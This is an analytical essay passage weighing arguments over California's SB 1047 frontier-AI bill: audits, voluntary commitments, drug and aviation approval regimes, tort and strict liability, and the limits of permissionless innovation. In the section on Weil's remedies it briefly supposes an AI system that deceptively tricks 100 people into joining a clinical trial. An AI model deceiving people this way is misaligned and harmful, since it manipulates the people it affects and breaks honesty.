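Mowshowitz called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get", arguing that legislators would hurriedly write something much harsher after a disaster. After the veto, Astral Codex Ten, a sympathetic blog, reported a similar warning from the bill's backers that the next bill would come from people less friendly to the industry. Opponents did not have to accept these political predictions. Dean Ball, responding to similar sentiments, suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements.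 That is closer to what California did the next year with SB 53.

Supporters also called the bill light-touch because, they said, it covered few firms, let each developer write its own protocol, did not require anyone to approve a model before release, and mostly required things companies had already promised to do.

| Claim | February draft | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms covered | Doubtful in the long run, because cheaper models of similar performance also counted | True, because of the $100 million floor |
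| The developer writes its own protocol | Partly true, because the developer had to follow official guidance | True, though an auditor checked compliance |
| No state approval before release | True, but the developer could not lawfully proceed if serious doubts remained | True |
| Companies had already promised it | True of testing and security, less so of the rest | The same, with annual audits added |

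### A small number of companies

In June, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told TIME that no existing system would qualify as a covered model. Critics replied that this could change. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman that officials could move the threshold up or down and that the rules could change overnight.

The enrolled text let the Government Operations Agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but it fixed the $100 million cost floor, adjusted only for inflation. The bill covered only models that exceeded both. At a cloud price of $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Once computing became cheaper than that, any model above the cost floor would also exceed 10^26 operations, so lowering the computing threshold would cover no additional models, and raising it could only exempt some. Mowshowitz was confident that prices would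 fall that far by 2027. He had heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people felt sure that no agency could lower the $100 million figure.

Jeffries's worry was therefore wrong about the enrolled text, at least on price. It had more basis in the February version, whose clause on models of similar performance would, as Ball had argued, eventually have covered startups without any rule change.

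The $100 million floor did not guarantee that the number of covered developers would stay small, because more of them might come to spend that much. Some might not be large companies. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, told Goldman that public bodies, philanthropic organizations and coalitions of researchers also train models, and that their work helps regulators understand the technology. A law that covers few developers can also place a heavy burden on each of them, or on startups that depend on their open-weight models. Mowshowitz conceded that the bill could affect such startups, but thought this would happen only when releasing the weights would have been negligent.

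### Whose safety plan?

Wiener denied that the bill was "command-and-control regulation delivered from on high by bureaucrats", but the February draft gave regulators a larger role than this suggests. A developer that could not make the positive safety determination had to implement all "covered guidance", which included guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as well as the best practices of rival developers and recognized experts. The developer wrote its own protocol, but that protocol had to meet any further criteria the division set.

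The enrolled bill required developers only to consider NIST's guidance on testing. Eight members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained that it made developers follow that guidance, which would have been a fair objection to the February version. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill, correctly rejected the complaint in *Setting the Record Straight*.

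Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, considered the bill light-touch because it prescribed no particular way to evaluate or reduce risks and would adapt as the science improved. Jeffries identified a drawback of this flexibility when he complained that the standards were frustratingly vague. If the state had specified the tests, developers would have known what was required, but they would have had to run those tests whether or not they suited the model. Critics who objected to both vagueness and official standards were asking for no rule, which is a consistent position but not a criticism of how this rule was drafted.

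The state would have kept some influence through the auditors. As Calvin explained in his overview of the August amendments, the agency's rules for auditors became binding, whereas the Frontier Model Division would only have issued guidance. A developer might reasonably have written its protocol with those rules in mind.

### Promises already made

Wiener wrote that the testing that companies were already doing would substantially meet the bill's requirements. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangers such as biological misuse and cyberattacks, to protect unreleased weights against theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

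The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI summit in Seoul, are closer to the bill. The summit opened on 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate passed SB 1047. Each company promised to publish a framework that set thresholds for intolerable severe risks, to assess its models against those thresholds, and to explain what it would do as a model approached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", a passage that Russell and colleagues quoted to Newsom. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed these commitments too, and all three opposed the bill.

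Supporters were right to call the most contested duties light-touch. The bill's largest opponents had said they would test for catastrophic misuse, publish a safety plan and refuse to release models that posed an unacceptable risk. These commitments badly weaken those companies' claim that nobody could comply. In CalMatters' *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, Gandhi accused Google and Meta of lobbying against a bill that would codify their own promises.

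But neither set of commitments included annual compliance audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whistleblower protection, or a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Supporters thought these additions would cost little. To estimate the cost of an audit, Mowshowitz relied on a prediction market in which traders gave an 81 percent chance that it would be less than $500,000, though he admitted that very few people had traded on it. Three yearly audits at that price would cost 1.5 percent of a $100 million training run, somewhat above his own estimate of at most 1 percent. His figures don't include the developer's staff time.

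The critics' more basic answer was that a promise differs from a legal duty even when the words match. A company can reinterpret, postpone or drop a voluntary commitment, and under the Seoul text it sets the thresholds itself. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have argued that a risk was unreasonable, and a court would have decided. For a developer that opposed the bill, this difference was the entire burden. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, noted that the bill would add legal obligations and enforcement to the voluntary commitments, but understated the penalties. Her figures of $50,000 and $100,000 were fines for operators of computing clusters, and developers would have faced far larger ones.

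This difference was why supporters wanted a law. Russell and colleagues argued that companies under pressure to release quickly will cut corners, and that those who keep their promises will lose ground to those who don't. According to Goldman, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that companies were already testing because of President Biden's executive order, which a later president could rescind. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so their signatories had accepted in principle that law would follow, although they had not agreed to this bill or to state legislation.

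Companies' existing practices are good evidence that the bill's duties were feasible, but poor evidence that they were light. Supporters who cite those practices to show that the duties were light must also explain why the bill was needed, and their explanation is always that it would bind companies in ways that the companies' promises did not.

### What a permission regime demands

Bengio and colleagues pointed to aircraft and medicines as technologies that industry and government had made safe through deliberate effort. Regulators do require permission for both.

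Before a company tests a new drug on people, it must file its plans and laboratory data with the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. Before it sells the drug, it must show that the drug is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that it works. Federal law requires the FDA to refuse approval if the tests do not show safety or if there is too little information to tell.

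SB 1047 did not require developers to show that a language model met a numerical safety target, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for airliners. The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer submits the design with test reports and calculations showing that it meets every applicable airworthiness standard, and the FAA must find that no feature makes it unsafe. For an airliner, any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at around one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can work toward that number because they know how often parts fail, but no comparable method exists for language models.

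| | New drug | Airliner design | SB 1047, February | SB 1047, enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Safety, and substantial evidence that the drug works | Compliance with every airworthiness standard | That it can exclude a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards give reasonable assurance | That it has tested the model and taken reasonable care |
| Who decides before release | FDA | FAA | The developer | The developer |
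| If the evidence is inconclusive | No sale | No certificate | The developer may not lawfully go ahead, but no official checks first | A careful developer may go ahead |

Supporters could truthfully say that the February draft required no permission, but a developer that could not resolve its doubts had to hold off, much as a drug company does. The think tanks objected mainly to that burden, so pointing out that the bill contained no license did not answer them until the standard changed in August. Calvin wrote that the bill had been light-touch "from its earliest stages", which is true of licensing but hard to defend for the standard of proof.

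The researchers' aviation example also weakens part of their case. They blamed relaxed rules and self-regulation for the horrific results at Boeing. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Yet one of the researchers' reasons for calling SB 1047 light-touch was that it relied on companies to assess themselves. These views are consistent only because the researchers regarded the bill as the "bare minimum" and would have liked more. A critic who feared that a light first step would lead to heavier regulation could find some support in their letter.

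Supporters also said that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. Opponents claimed in their August letter, which the R Street Institute published, that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the European Union's AI Act. Both claims are defensible. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and its act regulates many uses of AI that SB 1047 did not cover. But the EU act does not require developers of such models to undergo an annual independent audit or build a full shutdown capability, as SB 1047 would have. The supporters' comparison with China is easier to accept, because China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch.

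### When "reasonable" feels like "certain"

Critics also doubted that the standard would work in practice as supporters described. A developer can't know in advance how much care a jury will require. Because it risks a lawsuit if it takes too little and loses only money and time if it takes too much, its lawyers may advise it to act as though the law required certainty.

The strength of this incentive depends on when the state can impose penalties. Suppose the developer of the $150 million model from the earlier example could take a precaution that does nothing for safety but lowers the chance that a court would find a violation by two percentage points. Under the bill's text before August, the state could fine a company up to about $15 million over its protocol even if no harm occurred, so for a company that expected such a suit, the precaution was worth up to 0.02 × $15 million, or $300,000.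 Under the enrolled text, the fine also required harm or an imminent threat. If the company put the chance of that at 1 in 100, the precaution was worth up to $3,000. Damages after a disaster could be far larger than the fine, but ordinary negligence law already exposed the company to them.

Among the bill's supporters, Russell and colleagues wrote that it might make developers think more carefully before releasing a model, and that this would not be a bad thing. Mowshowitz argued that a reasonableness standard was better for companies than the alternatives, which were a government checklist or liability for every harm regardless of how much care they took.

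The companies that the standard would have covered disagreed about it. Anthropic had objected to an earlier version partly because it let the Attorney General sue for negligence before any disaster. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Brice reported that the company still worried about broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements. OpenAI opposed the amended bill that month, arguing that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California.

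## Should the law govern models or their uses?

Most of the think-tank critics accepted that the law should deal with harmful AI, but they wanted it to address how people use models rather than how models are built. Adam Thierer had taken this position before SB 1047 existed, writing in R Street's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation* (2023) that rules "should focus on system outcomes instead of system inputs or design". He noted that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had similarly warned against rules that focus on mechanisms.

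Thierer argued that the country already had the means to regulate uses of AI. The FDA reviews medical devices that use AI. In February 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had Tesla recall its self-driving software and update more than 300,000 cars over the air. Other agencies police deceptive claims and hiring discrimination, and the courts deal with much of the rest. Thierer noted that the United States never had a Federal Computer Commission, yet nobody would call computers lawless. After the veto, R Street called targeted regulation combined with tort liability (the right of injured people to sue) "the superior way" to handle AI, despite its faults.

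Regulating outcomes can mean two things. A regulator can wait for a bad outcome and then act, as NHTSA does with recalls, or it can test how a product performs before sale without prescribing how to build it, as the FDA does with many devices. In the second sense, SB 1047 was closer to Thierer's principle than he acknowledged. The enrolled bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm but let them design the model as they liked. It used inputs mainly to determine which models it covered.

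The sector regulators also leave a gap. NHTSA has authority over cars, but no agency on Thierer's list clearly has authority over a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen. Targeted statutes can't add much either, because making a biological weapon and breaking into a power company's computers are already serious crimes. California already had laws against the uses that would cause the harms in SB 1047, and the disagreement was over whether those laws were enough.

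### The hacker's computer and the robber's car

Critics defended the principle mostly by analogy. The Foundation for American Innovation cited MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who in 2000 used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and other websites offline with a simple attack. The foundation thought prosecuting Microsoft for that, or making it certify in advance that nobody would use a PC for cybercrime, would have been ludicrous. By the same reasoning, if a hacker fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker is at fault, not Meta. Dean Ball argued in an op-ed quoted by Chamber of Progress that investigating a developer over a customer's phishing email would be like prosecuting Ford because a robber drove a Mustang to a bank.

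Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that the law is generally averse to holding the makers of general-purpose products liable for what customers do with them. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

But the analogies suit some uses of AI better than others. Ford contributes almost nothing to a robbery, because a robber without a Mustang would use another car, and it couldn't have built a Mustang that works for shoppers but not for robbers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do something close to that by training the model to refuse certain requests and by finding and closing suspicious accounts. If the model only corrects the grammar of a phishing email, the comparison with Ford holds. If it supplies expertise that a would-be poisoner lacks and can't easily get,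 the developer is more like an explosives dealer, whom the law regulates before anyone misuses the explosives.

The MafiaBoy case also weakens the argument that holding the culprit responsible is enough, because a 15-year-old could not have paid even $7.5 million, the lowest estimate the foundation reports of the damage he caused. The highest is $1.2 billion, which the foundation cites to show that an attack could reach the bill's $500 million threshold more easily than people might expect.

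The foundation conceded more than Thierer. It would have called the bill "perfectly sensible" if the bill had only required testing and reporting for the largest models and the most severe risks. It accepted that cybersecurity duties should arguably be in place before a large training run, and thought developers should have to certify a model's safety, at most, before deployment. These are rules about models and their capabilities. Later amendments largely addressed the foundation's complaint about timing, since the enrolled text put the assessment of the model after training.

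### What negligence law already asks

Thierer's alternative includes tort law, which may make a model's developer liable as well as the hacker who misuses it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone, including AI developers, owes a duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably endanger. In one of their examples, a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that he could not have written alone. They think the company is plausibly liable.

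Under the modern trend in case law, a third party's crime relieves a defendant of responsibility only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI developers have publicly warned about misuse, so it would be hard for them to call it unforeseeable. But the outcome is uncertain. Courts have allowed some suits against manufacturers for failing to build in safeguards and rejected others against gun makers, partly because they thought such liability undesirable. Courts in different states could also reach different answers.

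Brookings argued that because developers already had a duty of reasonable care, SB 1047 largely clarified what that care meant and did not create a new burden. This is a good answer to critics who endorsed tort law but objected that the bill would make developers liable for misuse, since a jury could already hold them liable for it. But the argument leaves out parts of the bill that negligence law lacks, such as annual audits and the Attorney General's power to go to court before anyone was hurt.

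Ball doubted that existing law had as much force as this suggests. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, written for Hyperdimensional after the veto, he describes an informal wall that shields software from liability. Companies disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, and lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a programmer owes. He thought the wall was cracking, and that tort liability probably did apply to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force, because American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common.

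The cases so far support Ball's view that the wall is cracking. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a first wave of suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss one against Character.AI, and the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. California also passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the Assembly privacy committee's summary. So the critics' alternative works to some extent when one person is injured, the cause is identifiable and the defendant can pay, but SB 1047 was about harms that might have none of these features.

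### When the firm cannot pay

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets, and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The firm can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, and victims would bear the other $900 million.

Now suppose that safeguards costing $200 million would halve the risk. They would reduce society's expected loss by 0.5 percent of $100 billion, or $500 million, so they are well worth buying. Their value to the firm depends on the liability rule.

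- Under strict liability, which makes the firm pay however careful it was, the safeguards cut the firm's expected loss from $100 million to $50 million. They are worth $50 million to it.
- Under negligence, a firm that buys the safeguards has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, if the court judges correctly. The safeguards save it the whole $100 million.

Either way, a firm that considered only its own finances would not spend the $200 million. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because a court can't collect more than the firm has. The problem is worse for measures that would make a disaster smaller but no less likely. Reducing the loss from $100 billion to $20 billion would be worth $800 million to society but nothing to this firm under strict liability, because either loss would bankrupt it.

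Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. The first carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the second is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either loss would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. He prefers negligence partly for this reason, because a firm that can avoid liability by being careful benefits from taking care even when a loss would ruin it.

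These sums leave out a good deal, including executives' concern for their reputations and their wish not to kill people. But Ball, who opposed SB 1047, reached much the same conclusion about incentives. The evidence persuaded him that liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to ignore losses of that size.

Courts also have trouble with very large harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous, and that a tort case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment. Victims must also trace their injury to a particular model. Damages can't undo deaths, and although relatives of the dead can sue, an event that kills whole families leaves fewer people to do so.

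Ramakrishnan also objects that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their models' dangers and publishing what they find, because doing so creates evidence for future plaintiffs. That is a bad incentive when the public depends on developers to discover the risks. Although he defends negligence as the best basis for tort law, he calls liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and he concludes that government or neutral experts need to check developers' work in advance. SB 1047's duties to test, record and publish would have directly addressed the disincentive to investigate and publish, as would a narrower disclosure law.

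The bill's fines would not have solved the problem of companies being unable to pay for the harm they cause. A penalty of 10 or 30 percent of the cost of computing is trivial next to $100 billion in damage, and a bankrupt company could not pay it anyway. But the bill would also have imposed duties on companies while they were still solvent.

### The user out of reach and the model beyond recall

Punishing the user works only if the police can find him and the threat of prison deters him. An anonymous hacker abroad may be beyond the reach of a California court, and a terrorist who expects to die has little reason to fear prison. The developer may then be the only party whose behavior the law can change, though a foreign company that publishes its model's weights online may be equally hard to reach.

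In Thierer's Tesla example, NHTSA could rely on a recall because Tesla could send new software to every car. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but can't delete the old one from other people's computers. If the law applied only after a harmful use, the danger would therefore come to light too late for anyone to withdraw the model.

This is a strong reason to judge the decision to publish at the time of publication, but it doesn't show what the judgment should be. Ramakrishnan argues that publishing a model with real hacking ability might sometimes help defenders more than attackers, particularly once similar models are common. Negligence law can weigh that benefit. Looking only at the eventual misuse obscures both the benefit and the risk.

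Some academics agree with the critics' principle. Wang and colleagues think rules should generally follow applications and consequences, because a single model can write children's stories, draft contracts or screen job applicants, and each use has its own dangers. A rule that covers every use can be based on little except the model's size, so it will be broad but shallow. They also warn that companies will design around technical definitions. When the European Union regulated crops modified with recombinant DNA, seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may have been no safer. They cite SB 1047 as an example of relying too much on testing a model without knowing how people will use it.

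Yet they allow rules aimed at the technology itself on three conditions: rules about uses are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Their example is nuclear safety, and they see the risk of catastrophe from generative AI as a similar challenge. By these tests, a law on AI models would be a poor way to deal with biased hiring, because the law can reach the employer and the applicant can sue. The argument for a model-level rule is much stronger when the law can't reach the user, the loss is too large to compensate and the model's release can't be undone. SB 1047 was limited to harms of roughly that kind, but its supporters and critics disagreed on the factual question of whether those harms are plausible enough to meet the second condition.

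### A critic who wanted more liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, criticized the bill from the opposite side in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in May 2024. He called the bill an important first step and its precautions reasonable, but objected that it held developers liable only if they left out a precaution that the statute required. A developer that took every required precaution and still caused a disaster would not have broken the law. Weil argued that no list of precautions can be relied on, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. He feared that developers would focus on keeping the Attorney General from proving a violation rather than on making their systems safe.

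Thierer objected that the state would intervene before any harm had occurred, while Weil objected that it might not act even after harm had occurred. The August amendments strengthened Weil's criticism by lowering the standard to reasonable care.

One safeguard Weil listed weakens his complaint, though. The bill told developers not to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so training one could itself violate the bill, whatever other precautions they took. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about ordinary negligence law, under which a court can find that an activity was too dangerous to undertake at all.

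Weil's alternative was strict liability, which American law already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he compares AI developers to the owner of a pet tiger, who must pay for a bite even if the cage was well built. Under a leading legal restatement, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training the largest models is clearly uncommon. But courts are slow to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they usually apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them.

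One of his two remedies for judgment-proof firms, which could not pay the damages for a catastrophe, is punitive damages for near misses. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still has the money. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (August 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion, and each victim would receive another $20 million.

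That award would be 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts resist high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness. Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2 percent. He replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have the advantage of knowing how the system failed. The method also depends on near misses, and he concedes that it would not work if the first serious failure were the catastrophe.

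His other remedy is compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the firm in the earlier example had to carry $40 billion of cover, it and its insurer would together have $50 billion at stake. Halving the risk would save them $250 million, enough to justify the $200 million safeguards, provided that the insurer could recognize the lower risk and reduced its premium. An article in Lawfare proposes another way to put more money at stake, which is to have the frontier firms share residual liability.

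| | Critics' alternative | SB 1047 as enrolled | Weil's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before any harm | Those that sector regulators already impose | Protocol, tests, safeguards, audits | Insurance that rises with dangerous capabilities |
| A careless developer causes harm | Negligence damages, as far as it can pay | The same, and a fine | Full damages, from insurance if necessary |
| A careful developer causes harm | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Full damages |

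### Would strict liability satisfy a defender of permissionless innovation?

If critics of SB 1047 objected only to interference before harm, strict liability should in principle have satisfied them. It is based more fully on outcomes than anything R Street proposed. The state prescribes no tests, reviews no protocols and leaves design entirely to the developer, who may release any model but must pay for the harm it causes.

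Under Weil's plan, a developer can't deploy a model unless it persuades an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital instead. He calls this a bit of a hybrid between liability and advance regulation, and expects developers to win over insurers partly by demonstrating safety. The developer would again bear the burden of proof, but a private company would be the judge. If one insurer refused, the developer could try another, an option FDA applicants don't have. Dropping the insurance requirement, though, would leave strict liability with the payment problem in its worst form.

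Strict liability could also discourage useful work. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks for code that probably has an innocent purpose but could be used maliciously. A strictly liable developer pays for the malicious uses and collects only a small part of the benefit of the innocent ones, so it has reason to refuse everyone who asks. Weil answers that governments should subsidize the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about that particular request.

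No prominent defender of permissionless innovation seems to have accepted the bargain. Thierer recommends tort law, but his praise of Section 230 suggests that he also values protection from it. Ball, who considered the question most fully, fears strict liability. He observes that COVID vaccines and SpaceX's launches had liability waivers, and concludes that innovation tends to follow limited liability. He does not mention that both also needed a federal agency's permission.

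He suggests similar exchanges as compromises. Developers might accept a regulator, public or private, in return for immunity or firm limits on liability, or they might earn protection by following best practices written by the industry. For catastrophic risk he also mentions collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, which Weil rejects for AI because it caps what the companies owe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) developed the first idea into a full proposal. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that volunteered, and certification would protect those developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse. Thierer had offered lawsuits after the harm as the alternative to checks beforehand, while Ball would accept voluntary checks beforehand to avoid such lawsuits.

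## Does permissionless innovation make an exception for catastrophe?

SB 1047 was about mass death and very large losses, and in such cases even defenders of permissionless innovation accept some precaution. Thierer added a section on this to the 2016 edition of his book because readers of the first edition had asked him about it more than anything else. He wrote that permissionless innovation should remain the norm in the vast majority of cases, but that a threat of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm could require "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle. In 2022 he repeated the four adjectives and changed "could" to "should", though he still thought very few technologies would qualify.

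In theory, the two sides only had to settle whether the dangers of large AI models met four conditions, but the conditions are hard to apply, and Thierer has not always stated them the same way.

### Uranium and bazookas

Thierer gives two examples of precaution he accepts, government restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas. A table in the same chapter adds a fifth condition, that the harm be highly probable, and clarifies some of the others. It contrasts tangible, or physical, harm with psychic harm, and immediate harm with harm on a "distant / unclear timeline".

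His own examples would fail if a harm had to meet all five conditions. Most people who hold uranium are very unlikely to build a bomb with it, and a bazooka can't cause a catastrophe in the usual sense. Governments restrict both because a holder could do serious harm and few people have a legitimate need for them. This reasoning is sensible, but it weighs the conditions against each other instead of requiring all five.

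The full list of conditions is also too strict, since meeting it justifies only light precaution. If a harm were highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, almost everybody would want a ban, and light precaution would be an odd response. Light measures make most sense when one of the conditions is missing, such as when a harm would be terrible but is unlikely.

Thierer's other tool, benefit-cost analysis, avoids this problem. He calls it essential to deciding when precaution makes sense. It multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a large enough loss can make up for a low probability. He adds that it generally weighs against preemptive rules until every other option has been exhausted.

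He is also willing to relax the conditions. He finds prudence easier to defend for human cloning and genetic enhancement because they bear on what it means to be human, even though their harms are neither clearly physical nor immediate.

### From killer robots to code

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, applied the exception to AI eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The study, written for R Street, was partly a reply to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thierer wanted to reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, and warned that people who call every new technology catastrophic will make the public less responsive to the few real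 dangers.

His clearest case is lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". He writes that everyone would agree that these risks are tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, though he leaves out "immediate", and that avoiding them may take some precautionary regulation. He is less sympathetic to such regulation for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most kinds of mental work. He argues that drones are "both tangible and trackable", whereas governing general intelligence is a far more open-ended challenge because it depends on intangible digital code.

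In the book, "tangible" describes the harm, but in this passage it describes the technology. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, the resulting deaths would be physical even though the code is intangible. Whether officials can control code is a fair question, but it concerns the remedy, not the seriousness of the threat.

Most of the study is about remedies, mainly global ones. Thierer responds at length to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who had argued that people cannot approach existential risks by trial and error. Thierer says this doesn't automatically make precaution the right default, and he cites Bostrom's own admission that stopping technological development would require nearly ending invention everywhere. Bostrom preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He also considered worldwide surveillance, which Thierer rejects as unworkable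 and likely to lead to repression. Thierer has little faith in treaties either, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret program to make them. Thierer recommends constant communication among governments and developers, professional codes and other soft law.

Much of Thierer's argument has little bearing on SB 1047, a state law for developers that needed no treaty or surveillance of foreign laboratories. He also argues that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware, but nobody trains models large enough for SB 1047 to cover that way. His strongest relevant point is that rival countries won't stop, so restraint could leave the United States exposed. That is a strong argument against a long delay, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to write a test plan and follow it.

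Thierer even suggested giving existing know-your-customer guidelines and whistleblower procedures a greater chance to help with AI risks. SB 1047 included binding versions of both, with know-your-customer rules for operators of computing clusters and whistleblower rules covering developers' employees.

### The bill's harms against the four conditions

The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists three specific kinds of critical harm and a residual category.

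| Critical harm | Tangible (physical) | Immediate | Irreversible | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Mostly | Disputed | Deaths yes, damage mostly no | Deaths yes, damage doubtful |
| The same losses from a model acting with little supervision, in ways that would be criminal for a human | Mostly | Disputed | Deaths yes, damage mostly no | Deaths yes, damage doubtful |
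| Other grave harms of comparable severity | Depends on the harm | Disputed | Depends on the harm | Yes, if truly comparable |

Mass casualties are plainly irreversible and catastrophic, although the bill never defined how many deaths or injuries it meant. The alternative threshold of $500 million in damage fits Thierer's exception less well, because people can usually replace property and the sum is roughly a hundredth of one percent of California's annual economic output. MafiaBoy's attacks may have cost more than twice as much, and few people remember them as a catastrophe. The legislature could have stayed safely within the exception by setting a much higher figure.

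Most of the harms are tangible by the book's definition, because they consist of deaths, injuries and broken equipment. Critics who called the harms theoretical, including the signatories of the August letter to Newsom, meant that nobody had shown that AI models would cause them. They were asking for evidence that the harms were likely, and Thierer's table has a separate row for probability.

In the bill's findings, the California Legislature came close to conceding that the harms were not immediate, writing that "future development" in AI "may also have the potential" to create novel threats. In mid-2024, no existing system was large enough for the bill to cover.

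Supporters could reply that the main duties would not have applied until a developer planned a large enough model, and that whether the danger was immediate could be judged then. But this works only if a model's size is a good guide to its danger, which critics denied. The early drafts handled the problem better because they depended on a hazardous capability, which a model either has or lacks when it is tested, while a critical harm always lies in the future.

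A better reply is that the last chance to prevent a harm may come long before the harm, as it does when a developer publishes a model's weights. A rule that recognizes only immediate harms would let the state act only after that chance had passed. Thierer's phrase "unclear timeline" has a similar problem. California regulates how people build without knowing when the next great earthquake will strike, although earthquakes, unlike AI catastrophes, have a long record.

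### A danger without a record

The supporters' case rests heavily on that difference. If a harm has never happened, nobody can produce evidence that it has, so requiring evidence of actual harm settles the question in advance. The decision will always be to wait, whether the danger is real or imaginary.

A short record without accidents also provides little evidence about rare events. After *T* years without an event, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* a year, at 95% confidence. GPT-4 had been public for about 17 months when the legislature voted, so the absence of a catastrophe was statistically compatible with a rate of two a year. Nobody believed the rate was anywhere near that high, but the record alone couldn't justify that belief. Ruling out a rate of one catastrophe a century this way would take 300 years without one, with the models unchanged throughout.

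Thierer ends his 2023 study with a historical lesson that has the same difficulty. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the century was out unless a single government held all the major weapons. No world government emerged and human life did not end, so his prediction was wrong. But 72 years without a nuclear war are still compatible with an annual risk of about 4 percent, so we can't tell from the record whether he misjudged the danger or the world was lucky.

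This argument shows that requiring actual harm is the wrong test, but it doesn't show that large AI models are dangerous, because absurd fears also lack a track record of harm. Supporters still needed indirect evidence, such as what models can do in tests and how close they have come to causing harm. Thierer's milder standard of "concrete potential harm" allows such evidence.

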